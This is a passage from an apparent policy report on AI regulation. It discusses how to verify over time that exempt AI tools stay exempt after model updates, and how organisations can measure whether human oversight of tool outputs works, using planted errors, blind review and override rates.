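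GPT-4 and Llama-3 are old models, and no one appears to have published the same test on current ones. The outcome is hard to predict because newer models tend to follow instructions more reliably, which would make a vendor's label more trustworthy, but they also give more specific and useful medical answers. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that ChatGPT Health already meets the device definition because its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms, but they did not measure its output.

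Inconsistent answers make any such test harder. Liu (2025) lists them, along with language models' broad range of functions, among the reasons such models strain a regulatory approach built to follow a device through its life cycle. If a model breaks its instructions in one emergency case out of 200, a tester who tries 100 such cases has a 61% chance of seeing no violation. The tester needs about 600 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and would have to repeat the test after each update.

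### Proposals for checking exemptions over time

The most direct proposal is to make providers reclassify a tool whenever its model changes. California and Colorado have adopted some of the rules this would need. California requires a business to update its risk assessment within 45 days of a material change. Colorado requires developers to tell deployers about any update likely to affect a tool's outputs or performance, including a change in model parameters, and to keep version records for three years.

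These duties apply only to uses that the law already covers. In Colorado, if an update lets an exempt summariser also rate applicants, the developer's duties begin only once the tool counts as covered, and the developer decides whether it does. A rule aimed at exemptions would have to require the provider to confirm at each update that the tool is still exempt.

At the Commission's figure of €100 per registration, the paperwork to confirm an exemption every month would cost €1,200 a year. Testing a new version would cost far more, and a small vendor that rents its model from a large developer may not learn of every change. For medical devices, the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, would limit costs by restricting periodic revalidation or monitoring to AI whose output is unpredictable and could do patients real harm.

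Reclassification covers only the tool, so it would miss a change in how people use it. An organisation can measure the tool's influence directly by planting wrong outputs and counting how many its staff correct. With 200 planted errors before an upgrade and 200 after it, a fall in the share corrected from 80% to 60% would be clear, but a fall from 80% to 75% could easily be chance. A firm that hires ten people a year has too few cases for this test, and a large one has to intercept every planted error before it harms an applicant or claimant. Staff may also resent the tests as a trap.

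In a blind review, a second person decides a sample of cases from the original files without seeing the tool's output, and the organisation compares the two sets of decisions. This avoids planting anything, but it also requires pairs of unaided reviewers for comparison, because people disagree even without software. If unaided colleagues agree 80% of the time and the aided reviewer agrees with an unaided one only 65% of the time, the tool is probably changing decisions, though not necessarily for the worse. At the Home Office pilot's 72 minutes per transcript, 200 blind reviews of asylum cases would take 240 hours of reading, or about six working weeks for one person.

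Publishing override rates would cost much less, since many systems already log them. But a low rate is ambiguous, and publishing the rates could encourage manipulation. A manager could tell staff to change one output in ten to make their review look meaningful. The rates would be more useful if published with the time spent on each case and the share of known errors that staff corrected.

The most demanding proposal would require an organisation to show that human oversight works before relying on it. In 2022 the legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. Green would require public agencies to show by experiment that their staff can oversee a particular tool, and to submit the evidence to public review before adopting the tool. Colorado's definition of meaningful human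 review requires a reviewer who "does not default to the system output", which an organisation can hardly demonstrate without studying its reviewers.

But such proof could cost more than complying with the duties the tool is exempt from. A vendor of duplicate-detection software should not have to run a trial. Even a good trial shows only how staff behaved at the time, with that version of the tool and that workload. A more proportionate rule would require evidence only when the decision-maker is likely to read the tool's output instead of the original document. That would cover CV and interview summaries but not programs that rename files. To apply the rule, authorities would need to know how often staff open the originals, which few organisations seem to record.
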